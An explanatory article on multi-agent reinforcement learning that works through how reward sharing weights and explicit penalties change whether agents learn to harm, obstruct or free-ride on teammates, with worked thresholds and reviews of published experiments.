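# Shared rewards and penalties for harming teammates in multi-agent reinforcement learning

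## Teams of learning agents and how one member can harm another

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error how to act in one environment. The agents may be warehouse robots, drones, trains on a simulated network or characters in a video game. Agents on the same side can harm each other, for example by hitting a teammate with a stray shot, crashing into one another or blocking the only corridor. The learning procedure does not prevent this. Agents learn whatever raises their reward, so the designer's choice of reward largely determines whether they learn to avoid hurting teammates, ignore the harm, or become so careful that they stop cooperating.

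### Reinforcement learning and the Markov game

In reinforcement learning, a single agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. The agent learns which actions are good only from rewards, so an outcome that never changes its reward, immediately or later, does not affect what it learns.

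For several agents the standard model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 under the name stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for the starting state, a transition function T and one reward function per agent. At every step all agents choose at the same moment, and their choices together make up the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The game then passes from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and agent i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′). Because Rᵢ depends on the whole joint action, a teammate's shot can cost agent i something. But each agent has a reward function of its own, so the victim's loss need not appear anywhere in the offender's reward. (In many applications the agents see only part of the state, and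 the model then gives each of them an observation function as well.)

The relationship between the agents' reward functions determines the kind of game. In a cooperative game the functions are identical (Rᵢ = Rⱼ for every pair of agents), so each agent receives the full shared reward. In a competitive game the rewards add up to a constant, usually zero, as in chess, where the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. In all other games, called mixed-motive, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of driving, where all cars lose from a collision but each also earns reward for keeping its own journey short.

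Calling agents a team does not determine which of these games they are playing. Robots in one warehouse are teammates in the ordinary sense, but if each is rewarded only for its own deliveries, the game is mixed-motive and one robot can profit by delaying another. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) argues that a shared reward removes this possibility, because no agent can then improve its own return without improving everyone else's. A shared reward can also be easier to define. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) points out that a suitable reward for each agent can be hard to define even when a single reward for the group is trivial. However, a shared reward does not show which agents earned it, which is the problem of credit assignment.

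### Learning beside other learners

The simplest way to train such agents is independent learning. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm on its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. Alternatively, one central learner can choose the joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three robots with six actions each have 6³ = 216 joint actions. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 11 by 11 grid, where two agents had to collect one item that either could lift alone and one that needed both. The independent learners improved faster because each had 6 actions to explore in a state, while the central learner had 36. Both approaches ended at the same 13-step solution.

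Independent learning has a weakness that bears directly on harm. From the position of agent i, the chance of reaching state s′ after its own action aᵢ is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, the sum runs over every combination of those actions, and the product runs over the other agents' policies πⱼ. The teammates' policies sit inside the formula. As the teammates learn, πⱼ changes and Tᵢ changes with it, although the rules of the environment are the same as before. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem.

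Suppose an agent is learning whether to fire down a corridor. Early in training, its teammate wanders at random and is in the line of fire half the time. Later, the teammate has learned to keep clear and is there only one time in twenty. The same shot is now ten times less likely to hit the teammate, so an estimate based on early experience is badly out of date. Algorithms that store and reuse old experience make this problem worse, because they keep learning from episodes in which the teammate still wandered at random.

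In the usual compromise, centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm uses information from all agents during training, often in simulation, and each agent then acts on its own observations alone. In a common version, each agent has a policy that receives only local observations and a critic, a second network that estimates returns and may receive all agents' observations. Only the policy is used after training. *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* (2026) applies MADDPG, an algorithm of this family, to two opposing teams of robots. One team's reward encourages aiming at the enemy while avoiding obstacles and accidental attacks on allies. A critic with access to every robot's position has enough information to connect a shot with the ally it hit, but after training the policy depends on what its own robot can observe.

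### What one teammate can do to another

The simplest way one agent can harm another is by damaging it directly. In the Apprentice Firemen Game, from *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), two agents must put out a fire, and each chooses an explosive device, a fire extinguisher or a fire blanket. If one agent sets off the explosive while the other is using the extinguisher, flying debris can hit the one with the extinguisher. The blanket is less effective against the fire but gives protection.

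Collisions are different because both agents usually suffer, and often neither is more to blame. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) counts an attempt by two robots to swap places as a collision, because each is trying to enter a cell that the other still occupies. The terms "offender" (the agent that does the damage) and "victim" (the teammate that suffers it) fit such a case badly.

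Obstruction delays a teammate or keeps it from reaching its goal, without damaging it. *PRIMAL* (2018), a method for teaching many robots to find paths through a crowded grid, had to deal with agents that stopped at their own goals and blocked others from reaching theirs.

An agent can also take or withhold what a teammate needs, such as resources or information. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that gather resources, each rewarded individually for what it picks up. One agent can then do best by going first for the resource near the other, even though the whole job takes longer. In *TanksWorld* (2020), a simulated tank battle for research on AI safety, allied tanks within a set distance of each other relay reports of the threats they observe. A tank that drives out of range can break the chain of reports and leave its allies unaware of enemies that only it can see.

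Any of these acts can have different causes, and the cause matters more than the form of the act when choosing a reward. Some harm is accidental. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) places two agents at equal distances from a door that both must pass through. Each follows its shortest path, so they arrive together and block each other. Each agent receives a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 50 for reaching its goal, so the jam hurts both. The incentives are not the problem, and one remedy the paper proposes is an additional target that sends the agents around each other when their distances are equal.

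The *PRIMAL* agents, by contrast, benefit from obstructing their teammates, behavior the paper calls "selfish". *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* (2024) describes a later system for the same kind of task, and its reward table shows the incentive clearly. An agent gets no penalty for staying on its own goal but a penalty of 0.3 for every move. Without some further term in the reward, an agent that steps aside for a teammate is penalized and gets nothing back.

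Risking harm to a teammate can sometimes help the team. In the Apprentice Firemen Game, setting off an explosive endangers a teammate with an extinguisher, but the most effective combination is for both agents to use explosives. Learners may miss this combination and settle for something safer because the best joint action looks bad on average while teammates are still exploring, a failure called relative overgeneralization. In the simulated air battles of *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one version of the reward extended the penalty for friendly fire to both the offender and the victim. Friendly fire became rarer, but more battles ended in draws, and the paper concludes that accepting some risk of friendly fire can still improve combat performance. In both cases, the team benefits from agents being free to act when a hit is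 possible, not from the hit itself, and a reward that punishes every hit heavily enough may prevent them from acting.

### How harm reaches the reward

The rules of an environment sometimes prevent agents from harming teammates, so the reward doesn't have to. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a collection of multi-agent test games, including versions of Capture the Flag and King of the Hill in which players shoot at the opposing team with a beam that has no effect on teammates. Agents trained in these games get no practice in holding their fire to protect teammates, and the lack of harm to teammates is not evidence of how well the reward discourages it.

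Where the rules let agents harm teammates, the harm may not affect the reward, even when teammates share everything they earn. In the team versions of the survival game in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), teammates receive a shared reward, but a teammate's death does not directly change it. The paper suggests, as a possible explanation of what the agents learned, that this left more tolerance for "sloppy teammates". Whether or not that explanation is right, sharing a reward protects a teammate only if harm to that teammate lowers the shared reward.

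A second way to discourage harm is to reward agents for the team's result. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives drones a team bonus that depends on the progress of whichever drone is furthest from finishing, so a drone that delays a teammate can reduce the bonus for all of them, even without a separate penalty for obstruction. Similarly, *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (2022) has all trains share the rewards for departures and arrivals and the penalty for deadlocks, which encourages a single train to wait when waiting makes the whole network more efficient.

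How much harm to a teammate counts through the team's result depends on how the designer scores that result. In experiments on a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, *UneVEn* (2020) rewards the team for damaging and killing enemy units and subtracts allied losses multiplied by a weight p. An allied unit counts half as much as an enemy one at the benchmark's default of p = 0.5, and equally at p = 1. The enemy inflicts these losses, but a designer who wanted the team's result to reflect friendly fire would also have to choose a weight.

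The remaining option is an explicit harm penalty, a negative reward for damaging a teammate. *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* gives an agent a penalty of 2 for a collision and 1 for each teammate it blocks. Such a penalty needs a definition of harm that a program can check, which is easy for collisions. To detect blocking, *PRIMAL* computes the length of an agent's shortest path to its goal, then recomputes it with one of the other agents removed from the map. If the path becomes more than 10 steps shorter, the removed agent counts as blocking and receives a penalty of 2 if it is on its own goal. Because of this threshold, an agent that lengthens a teammate's route by 8 steps receives no penalty.

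*TanksWorld* reports allied, neutral and enemy kills separately for each tank and lets the researcher choose which of them count toward the reward. The paper's sample scheme gives a tank +1 for each enemy it destroys and −1 for each ally or neutral tank it destroys and for its own death. With five enemies and two neutral tanks in the scene, scores can range from −7 to 5. If the researcher leaves out the penalty for destroying allies, a tank that destroys one scores the same as a tank that spares it, unless losing the ally affects the score later in the battle.

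Real reward functions often combine the routes. Each of the mobile robots mentioned above loses 1 for a collision it is involved in and receives 1 when all robots are on their goals at the same time. A penalty can also be individual or shared. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), two of the compared methods penalize every agent by 1 for a collision, while the paper's own method penalizes only the agents that collided. The comparison therefore varies both the learning method and which agents are penalized.

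Suppose one member of a team can make an attack that raises its own reward by g = 1 and lowers one teammate's reward by h = 2. No other agent is affected, and if the agent doesn't attack, both it and the teammate receive 0. These are individual rewards, before any sharing or penalty. The attacker's reward already includes the gain of 1, but it reflects the teammate's loss of 2 only if the designer adds a harm penalty or a sharing weight, which sets how much of its teammates' rewards an agent receives.

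## Reward sharing and the incentive to harm a teammate

In this example the attack costs the team as a whole 1, but with individual rewards the agent learns to attack anyway. Designers who add a sharing weight commonly use one of two formulas. The mean form mixes an agent's own reward with the team average:

r′ᵢ = (1 − τ) rᵢ + τ (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

Here rᵢ is agent i's individual reward, n is the number of team members and τ lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 each agent keeps its individual reward, and at τ = 1 all members receive the team's average reward. OpenAI used this formula to train OpenAI Five, a system of five agents that played the video game Dota 2, and called τ "team spirit".

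The additive form leaves the agent's own reward whole and adds a fraction ρ of everyone else's:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + ρ × (sum of the other members' rewards)

At ρ = 1 each agent receives the team total. Researchers have also tried ρ = 0.5 in simulated air combat.

### When harm stops paying

In the additive form, suppose an attack raises the attacker's individual reward by g and lowers one teammate's by h. The attacker's reward after sharing then changes by g − ρh. This is zero at ρ = g/h, so with g = 1 and h = 2, the attack lowers the attacker's reward once ρ exceeds 1/2. The threshold is the same for any team size because the attack doesn't change the other teammates' individual rewards.

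In the mean form, the attack changes the team average by (g − h)/n, and the attacker's reward changes by

(1 − τ) g + τ (g − h)/n = g − τ [(n − 1) g + h]/n.

This is zero when τ = ng/((n − 1)g + h). The threshold is 2/3 for two agents, 5/6 for five and about 0.95 for twenty. Suppose a designer finds that τ = 0.7 stops two agents from attacking each other and keeps that value for a team of five. An attack then raises the attacker's reward by 0.3 − 0.14 = 0.16, so the incentive to attack returns.

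The two forms differ because the team average contains the agent's own reward and divides everyone's by n. An agent's own reward has a total weight of (1 − τ) + τ/n, and each teammate's has a weight of τ/n. As the team grows, the teammate's weight shrinks towards zero while the 1 − τ stays. Whether harm pays depends only on the ratio of the two weights, which is the ρ of the additive form:

ρ = τ / (n − (n − 1)τ)

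Setting τ = 2/3 with two agents or τ = 5/6 with five gives ρ = 1/2. The two forms therefore create the same incentive to harm a teammate once a designer converts one weight into the other, although the additive form produces larger rewards overall.

Game theorists have written the same weight in other ways. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) lets each agent keep a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) adds α times the whole group's reward to each agent's own, and shows that this model is equivalent to several others, including the mean form. In this model, the threshold for α depends on the agent's gain divided by the group's loss, which here is g/(h − g).

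| Rule | Reward after sharing | Threshold | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean form | (1 − τ) rᵢ + τ × average | τ = ng/((n − 1)g + h) | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Additive form | rᵢ + ρ × sum of others | ρ = g/h | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Willis and colleagues | s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of others | s = h/((n − 1)g + h) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Apt and Schäfer | rᵢ + α × total | α = g/(h − g) | 1 | 1 |

For τ, ρ and α, harm stops paying above the threshold. For s it stops paying below, because a smaller s means more sharing.

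When an act harms several teammates, h is the sum of their losses. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with two three-player versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. A player who refuses gains 1 and deprives the others of 3 in total. In one version the two others lose 1.5 each, and in the other a single player loses all 3. The threshold is s = 3/5 in both. But if players may choose whom to share with, the second version needs less sharing, because each player can give a quarter of its reward to the one player whose choice affects it and keep three quarters. A robot that only one neighbor can block could likewise share its reward with that neighbor alone.

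In a Markov game, g and h stand for changes in expected return, not in the reward of a single step. So h includes the rewards a destroyed tank would have earned in the rest of the battle. The thresholds also assume that the agent has learned how its actions affect its return, which may not be true even after training.

### Thresholds in trained agents

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided 30 learning agents into equal teams and gave each agent the average of its team's rewards. Random pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating lowered an agent's reward by c and raised its partner's by b. If ν is the chance that the partner is a teammate, an agent does at least as well by cooperating as by refusing when ν ≥ 2c/(b + c). Refusing to cooperate is a harm with g = c and h = b, so this condition is the two-agent threshold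 of the mean form with ν in place of τ. At c = 1 and b = 2, the threshold is again 2/3.

The agents cooperated more than this calculation predicts. Rewards roughly matched the prediction at b = 2, but at b = 5 and b = 10, every division into teams of two or more earned about as much as a single team of 30, although refusing was the better choice in 7 of those 12 cases. With five teams of six, agents cooperated with their teammates at both b = 2 and b = 5, but with outsiders only at b = 5. The formula describes a single meeting, while these agents met repeatedly and adapted to one another, so some teams may need less sharing than the threshold requires.

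Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold experimentally in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. In Commons Harvest, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, and a patch regrows only while it still holds at least one apple. An agent that takes the last apple gains 1 but deprives every agent of later harvests from that patch. Without reward sharing, groups of two to four agents kept the patches alive, but groups of five to seven stripped them because each agent bore a smaller part of the damage it caused.

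The researchers took seven agents that had already learned to overharvest and increased reward sharing in steps. When each agent kept a third of its reward (ρ = 1/3), the group collected 295 apples on average. When each kept 29% (ρ = 2/5), the group collected 540, and more sharing brought no further gain. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, the average rose from 4,173 at ρ = 2/5 to 4,613 at ρ = 1/2. That estimate is less certain because the researchers trained only five groups and the difference barely passed their lenient statistical test.

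They also trained agents that had never met another agent, and these did best in both games at the threshold rather than under full sharing. They suggest that an agent can more easily learn what its own actions achieved when it keeps a larger share of its own reward. Similarly, in Radke and colleagues' version of Clean Up, six agents earned more in two teams of three or three teams of two than in one team of six. These results suggest that sharing beyond the threshold can reduce a team's performance. But agents in these games do harm mainly by overharvesting or neglecting the river, so the results may not apply to agents that shoot each other.

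### Harm that full sharing allows

Under full sharing, the attacker's reward still rises whenever g exceeds h, because the team total rises. If the attacker gains 3 and the teammate loses 2, the mean-form threshold for two agents is 6/5. Since τ cannot exceed 1, no amount of mixing removes the incentive. A designer using the additive form could remove it by setting ρ above 3/2, but at ρ = 1.6 an agent would also give up 3 of its own reward to increase a teammate's by 2.

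Whether such an attack is a mistake depends on how well the rewards measure what the designer wants. The team is better off after the attack if the rewards count the full loss from a damaged robot. But if they count only half of that loss, full sharing puts the same error in every agent's reward.

The probability of hitting a teammate matters in the same way. In the earlier example of a shot down a corridor, suppose firing earns the agent 1 and a hit lowers the teammate's reward by 2. If the teammate is in the line of fire half the time, the expected loss is 1, so an agent under full sharing neither gains nor loses on average by firing. If the teammate is there only one time in twenty, the expected loss falls to 0.1, which is less than the gain, so the agent learns to fire and occasionally hits its teammate.

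A team reward that counts only winning discourages harm to teammates even less. Suppose each member receives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Because the members' rewards are already identical, changing τ has no effect, and changing ρ only rescales them. An injury affects these rewards only by changing the chance of winning. If the team would win 60% of matches with both members healthy and 55% with one of them injured, the injury lowers each member's expected reward by 0.05. If the attack that causes the injury also removes an enemy, and this raises the chance of winning by 8 percentage points, the net effect is to raise both members' expected reward by 0.03, including the injured member's. An injury after the match is decided has no effect on the reward. A designer who wants agents to avoid injuring teammates regardless of the effect on winning has to score injuries separately.

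### Free-riding

An agent can also harm its team by leaving the work to others. Suppose cleaning the river lowers the cleaner's reward by c and raises the others' rewards by b in total. Choosing not to clean is then equivalent to an attack with g = c and h = b. Cleaning becomes the better choice for the agent once τ exceeds nc/((n − 1)c + b), or once ρ exceeds c/b.

This calculation assumes that the cost of cleaning is part of the reward that the agents share. The result can reverse when effort has a private cost. Suppose each delivery adds 2 to a robot's reward and the designer mixes these delivery rewards across the team, but charges each robot separately for the energy it uses, which is 1 per delivery. A delivery is then worth

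2(1 − τ) + 2τ/n − 1

to the robot that makes it. In a team of five this falls to zero at τ = 5/8, and above that value a robot does better by standing still. But stopping the attack in the running example takes a τ above 5/6 in a team of five. No value of τ does both. Two robots do have a workable range, between 2/3 and 1. The additive form avoids the conflict because it never divides the robot's own 2, so the delivery is worth 1 at every ρ.

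Economists know this problem from Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which concerns workers whose effort nobody can observe and whose pay can depend only on the team's total output. Holmström proved that the most efficient levels of effort are not an equilibrium if the members divide the whole output among themselves. However they divide it, at least one member would gain by changing only their own effort.

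Border (2004) sets out the reasoning in *Moral hazard in teams*. At the efficient level of effort, working slightly less benefits a worker about as much as it reduces the team's output. Suppose one of five workers slackens and output falls by 1. To deter this, the worker's pay must fall by about 1. Nobody can tell who slackened, so each of the five must lose 1 in pay, or 5 in total. The members can't divide the output this way, because it has fallen by only 1. The proof doesn't assume that pay changes smoothly with output, so it also applies to clever bonus systems.

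The theorem shows that effort falls below the efficient level, not that it disappears. Yu and Pant (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, apply the argument to teams of software agents, where each agent's effort uses its own computing resources. They credit Holmström with showing that everyone shirks, which is a stronger claim than he proved. Suppose five workers produce output equal to the sum of their efforts, and exerting effort *a* lowers a worker's payoff by *a*²/2. The efficient effort is 1 per worker. With equal shares, each worker chooses 1/5, so total output drops from 5 to 1.

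The theorem also has exceptions. Border shows that efficient effort becomes possible if the team may throw output away, for example by paying everyone a bonus when output reaches the target and nothing when it falls short. Rasmusen (1987) found that the whole output can be divided efficiently among workers who dislike risk, provided they are wealthy enough or dislike risk enough. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, a later discussion paper, measuring output along several dimensions can also help. Five workers with one kind of effort each would generally need two measures of output, and two such workers would need three.

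Reward designers face a weaker version of Holmström's problem, because a reward is a number in a program and doesn't have to come out of a fixed budget. If the team's result rises by 1, all five agents can receive the full 1, so each weighs its own effort against the whole benefit of its work. Holmström's argument applies again when the designer divides the result by n, as the mean form does at τ = 1, while each agent still bears the full burden of its own effort.

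### Laziness without an incentive

If agents fully share their costs as well as their benefits, useful work raises every agent's reward, so none has an incentive to shirk. Agents can still learn to do little, but this is a failure of learning, because an agent that stays idle when it could help gets less reward than it could. Because of the credit assignment problem, the agent may never have learned which part of the shared reward depends on its own actions. Experiments have measured such laziness, and the remedies change how the learner divides credit. Increasing the sharing weight would not help, because it is already at its maximum.

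However, an agent that looks idle is not always lazy. In a 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, one agent trained with shared rewards in Clean Up cleaned the river full time and picked no apples, so it would appear to contribute nothing if only apples were counted.

In another game from the same study, Externality Mushrooms, agents that behaved selfishly had failed to learn what would earn them more. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so an agent that eats green ones gets a share later when its teammates eat the new ones. Even an agent with an individual reward does better this way. Agents that started with all five players present still ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones came many steps later. Agents that started alone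 and met the others one at a time learned to eat more green ones. Sharing rewards slightly worsened the group's result.

Mixing rewards can also make learning less stable. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, trained four bodyguard agents that shared a reward for shielding a person from bystanders, while each had an individual reward for keeping a proper distance from that person. They argue that adding the two rewards into one number can make learning swing between them. Their method estimates the two returns with separate critics, then updates each policy with the sum of the resulting updates. It learned better and more steadily than the standard algorithm MADDPG. Summing the updates still trains the agents towards the sum of the two rewards, so the improvement probably comes from better estimates rather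 than different incentives. The method also refined the team's critic in other ways, so it is hard to say how much separating the critics contributed.

### Social value orientation and unequal weights

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how much a person cares about other people's outcomes, and they often express it as an angle. At 0° only one's own reward counts, at 45° one's own reward and other people's count equally, and at 90° only other people's rewards count. In a simple linear version, an agent weights its own reward by cos θ and the average of its teammates' rewards by sin θ, so ρ = tan θ/(n − 1). At 45°, an agent would not make the attack in a team of two, where ρ = 1, but would in a team of five, where ρ = 1/4.

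Negative weights describe a competitive orientation, which *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines as maximizing the difference between one's own outcome and the others'. With ρ = −1 and two agents, the attack is worth 1 + 2 = 3 to the attacker, and it would still be worthwhile if the attacker lost 1 instead of gaining 1.

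McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used the angle differently, as a target. At each step they computed the actual angle θ(R) between an agent's reward and the average of the others' rewards, and subtracted a penalty for missing the target:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ_target − θ(R)|

The number w sets the size of the penalty. This formula rewards a particular distribution rather than a high total. Two agents are both at 45° whether they receive 1 each or 100 each. If they receive 10 each and one attacks, changing the rewards to 11 for the attacker and 8 for the victim, the attacker's angle drops to 36°. Whether the attack increases the attacker's reward after the penalty depends on w and on what both agents were already receiving, so there is no fixed threshold like g/h.

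When weights differ within a team, an agent's own weight determines whether it gains by attacking a teammate. In the additive form, an agent with ρ = 0.8 will not make the attack in the running example, but its high weight does not protect it from a teammate with ρ = 0.2, which still gains 0.6 by attacking it.

McKee and colleagues saw an uneven division of work in two games much like Commons Harvest and Clean Up. They trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing at a time, and looked closely at one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river and started cleaning while there were still apples to pick. In the harvest game, they more often left the last apple in a patch unpicked.

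Outcomes were also unequal when every agent had the same high weight. In populations where all agents had a target of 90°, most did the work and a few collected the apples. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, these populations scored 0.29 in the harvest game and 0.41 in the cleaning game. Mixed populations with an average target of 75° scored 0.76 and 0.87. They also earned more than three times as much in the cleaning game (1,939 against 564), but less in the harvest game (1,168 against 1,553).

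The researchers credit the diversity of the mixed populations, but the populations they compare also differ in average angle. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population shared, the mixed ones earned 764 against 666 in the harvest game and 6 against 1 in the cleaning game. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation among the mixed populations.

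## Penalties for harming a teammate: who pays, how much, and what agents learn

A sharing weight makes an agent's reward reflect everything its teammates gain or lose, whereas a harm penalty subtracts a number f from an agent's reward whenever one kind of event happens, such as a friendly hit. The designer has to choose the event, how large f should be, and whose reward to subtract it from.

### How large a penalty

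Suppose an agent can fire at an enemy past a teammate. With probability p the teammate is clear, the shot reaches the enemy and the agent earns g. Otherwise the shot hits the teammate, who loses h, and the enemy escapes. Waiting earns nothing. On average, firing changes the team's total reward by

pg − (1 − p)h,

so it beats waiting only when p exceeds h/(g + h). With g = 1, this threshold is 2/3 for h = 2 and 4/5 for h = 4. (In the earlier corridor example, the agent earned its 1 even when it hit the teammate, so it broke even at p = 1/2.)

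An agent with an individual reward doesn't lose h when it hits a teammate. If the designer penalizes it by f for each hit, it fires when p exceeds f/(g + f), which matches the team's threshold only when f = h. The table shows the effects of other penalties when g = 1 and h = 2, for an agent that has 1,000 chances to fire and knows p each time, with every value of p equally likely. The last column counts each hit as a loss of 2 and excludes the penalty.

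| Penalty f | Agent fires when p exceeds | Shots | Hits on the teammate | Team's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 500 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 333 | 56 | 167 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 200 | 20 | 140 |
| 8 | 8/9 | 111 | 6 | 93 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 4 prevents 36 of the 56 friendly hits, but the team ends up worse off because the agent also passes up shots worth taking. Over-caution means avoiding useful actions because they risk a penalty, at a net loss to the team. A drop in friendly hits therefore does not by itself show that a larger penalty is better.

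In this example, having no penalty is worse than having an enormous one. The opposite is true when teammates are rarely in the way. If p is always 0.95, an agent that fires every time gains the team 850 over 1,000 chances, and an agent that never fires forgoes that gain.

The right penalty also depends on what the reward already contains. Under full sharing, the agent's reward includes the victim's loss of h, so adding a penalty of f penalizes the agent twice for the same harm. The agent then avoids any attack with a gain between h and h + f, even though the attack would benefit the team. With g = 3, h = 2 and f = 2, an attack that is certain to hit a teammate raises the team's total by 1 but lowers the attacker's reward by 1. In the shooting example with g = 1, double counting raises the threshold from 2/3 to 4/5, the same threshold that a penalty of 4 on an individual reward would produce.

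When agents share only part of their rewards, the attacker already bears ρh of the harm h, and a penalty of (1 − ρ)h makes it bear the rest. For ρ = 1/2 and h = 2, the penalty is 1. With full sharing, a penalty still makes sense when the shared reward leaves out part of the harm, as a reward for winning can.

Discounting weakens a penalty that arrives late. In Pommerman, agents lay bombs that explode some steps later, so the penalty for harming a teammate can only come after the explosion. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives ten steps after the agent lays the bomb is discounted to about 1.2.

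Designers can avoid the delay by penalizing danger instead of damage. *Learning Visuomotor Policy for Multi-Robot Laser Tag Game* subtracts 10 from the attacking team's reward when an ally enters the shooting zone, the same as it does for hitting an obstacle. Allies enter the zone more often than they get hit, so agents have more examples to learn from. But the penalty for danger should equal the penalty for the harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. If one entry in twenty leads to a hit and the penalty for a hit is 2, the penalty for each entry should be 0.1. Applying the full 2 to every entry would make agents far too careful.

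### Charging the victim: an air-combat experiment

A penalty gives the agent that receives it a reason to change its behavior. Penalizing the shooter teaches it to hold its fire. If rewards are individual, penalizing only the victim leaves the shooter's threshold for firing unchanged but gives the victim a reason to keep out of the way. This can be better when moving aside loses little reward and passing up a shot loses a lot.

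*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) compares penalties of this kind in simulated battles between two teams of two aircraft. Each team has one fast, agile aircraft with rockets and a cannon that reaches 2 km, and one slower aircraft with no rockets but a cannon that reaches 4.5 km. A cannon can destroy any aircraft inside a cone in front of it. The researchers tested each reward in 1,000 battles, in which the learning team fought scripted opponents with twice as much cannon ammunition. A team wins by destroying all its opponents, and the battle is a draw if both sides still have an aircraft at the end.

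Under the base reward, an agent earns between 1 and 2 for destroying an opponent. It loses 2 if an opponent destroys it, 2 if it destroys its teammate and 5 if it flies out of bounds. Friendly fire therefore directly penalizes only the shooter, although the victim would lose 2 if an opponent had destroyed it. One variant also deducts 2 from the victim. Another keeps the base reward and adds half of the teammate's reward to each agent's own, which is the additive form with ρ = 1/2.

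The paper presents its results as plots, so only their direction is clear. The training curves were similar for all three rewards, but in the test battles the base reward did best and the half-shared reward worst. There were fewer friendly kills but more draws when the victim was also penalized, and from this the researchers infer that some risk of friendly fire is worth accepting.

The arithmetic of the shooting example supports their inference, since some risk is worth taking as long as the penalty for a hit is finite. The experiment supports it less firmly because the variant never increased the shooter's penalty. Each type of aircraft has its own policy, and a team of two contains one of each, so the additional penalty trains the victim's policy to avoid its teammate's line of fire. (The two policies share a network layer, so the shooter's behavior may change somewhat too.) Battles may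 have ended in draws because the aircraft kept out of each other's way, not because the shooters held their fire. Testing directly how penalties affect friendly fire would require varying the shooter's penalty, including removing it.

The plots also show that every event the researchers counted, including enemy kills, became slightly rarer when the victim received the penalty. Agents that fight less hit each other less, so one would need to compare friendly kills per enemy kill to find out whether the agents had become more careful or just less active.

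Whether the trade was bad depends on how much an aircraft is worth. If, in every 100 battles, the additional penalty turned five wins into draws but saved three aircraft, a designer who valued an aircraft at more than 5/3 of the difference between a win and a draw would prefer the penalty. A thousand battles are enough to measure one trained team's win rate to within about 3 percentage points, but they don't show how much the result would change if the researchers trained the team again.

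The half-shared reward seems to have failed for a different reason. Under the base reward, both types of aircraft earned about 1 on average. With sharing, the agile type earned more and the slower type less, which the researchers take as a sign of poor credit assignment and possibly of lazy agents. The additive form keeps an agent's own reward at full weight, so fighting was still as worthwhile for the slower aircraft, and the problem was probably in learning rather than incentives. Sharing also gives the victim half of the offender's penalty, so this variant includes a smaller version of the victim penalty.

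The same paper gives an example of other rewards interfering with penalties. To train aircraft to escape, the researchers first used only penalties: 2 for being shot down, 2 for destroying a teammate and 5 for leaving the map. When they added a reward of 0.1 per step for staying far from opponents and a penalty of 0.1 for coming close, the aircraft survived for slightly less time. The researchers attribute this to the small rewards, which can keep an aircraft's total positive even after it loses 2 for being destroyed. Over 300 steps, these rewards can add up to 30. But a destroyed aircraft also loses its future rewards, so a positive total doesn't by itself make destruction attractive. In a version that also rewarded speed, aircraft flew out of bounds more often, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the failure.

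### Collisions and blocked paths

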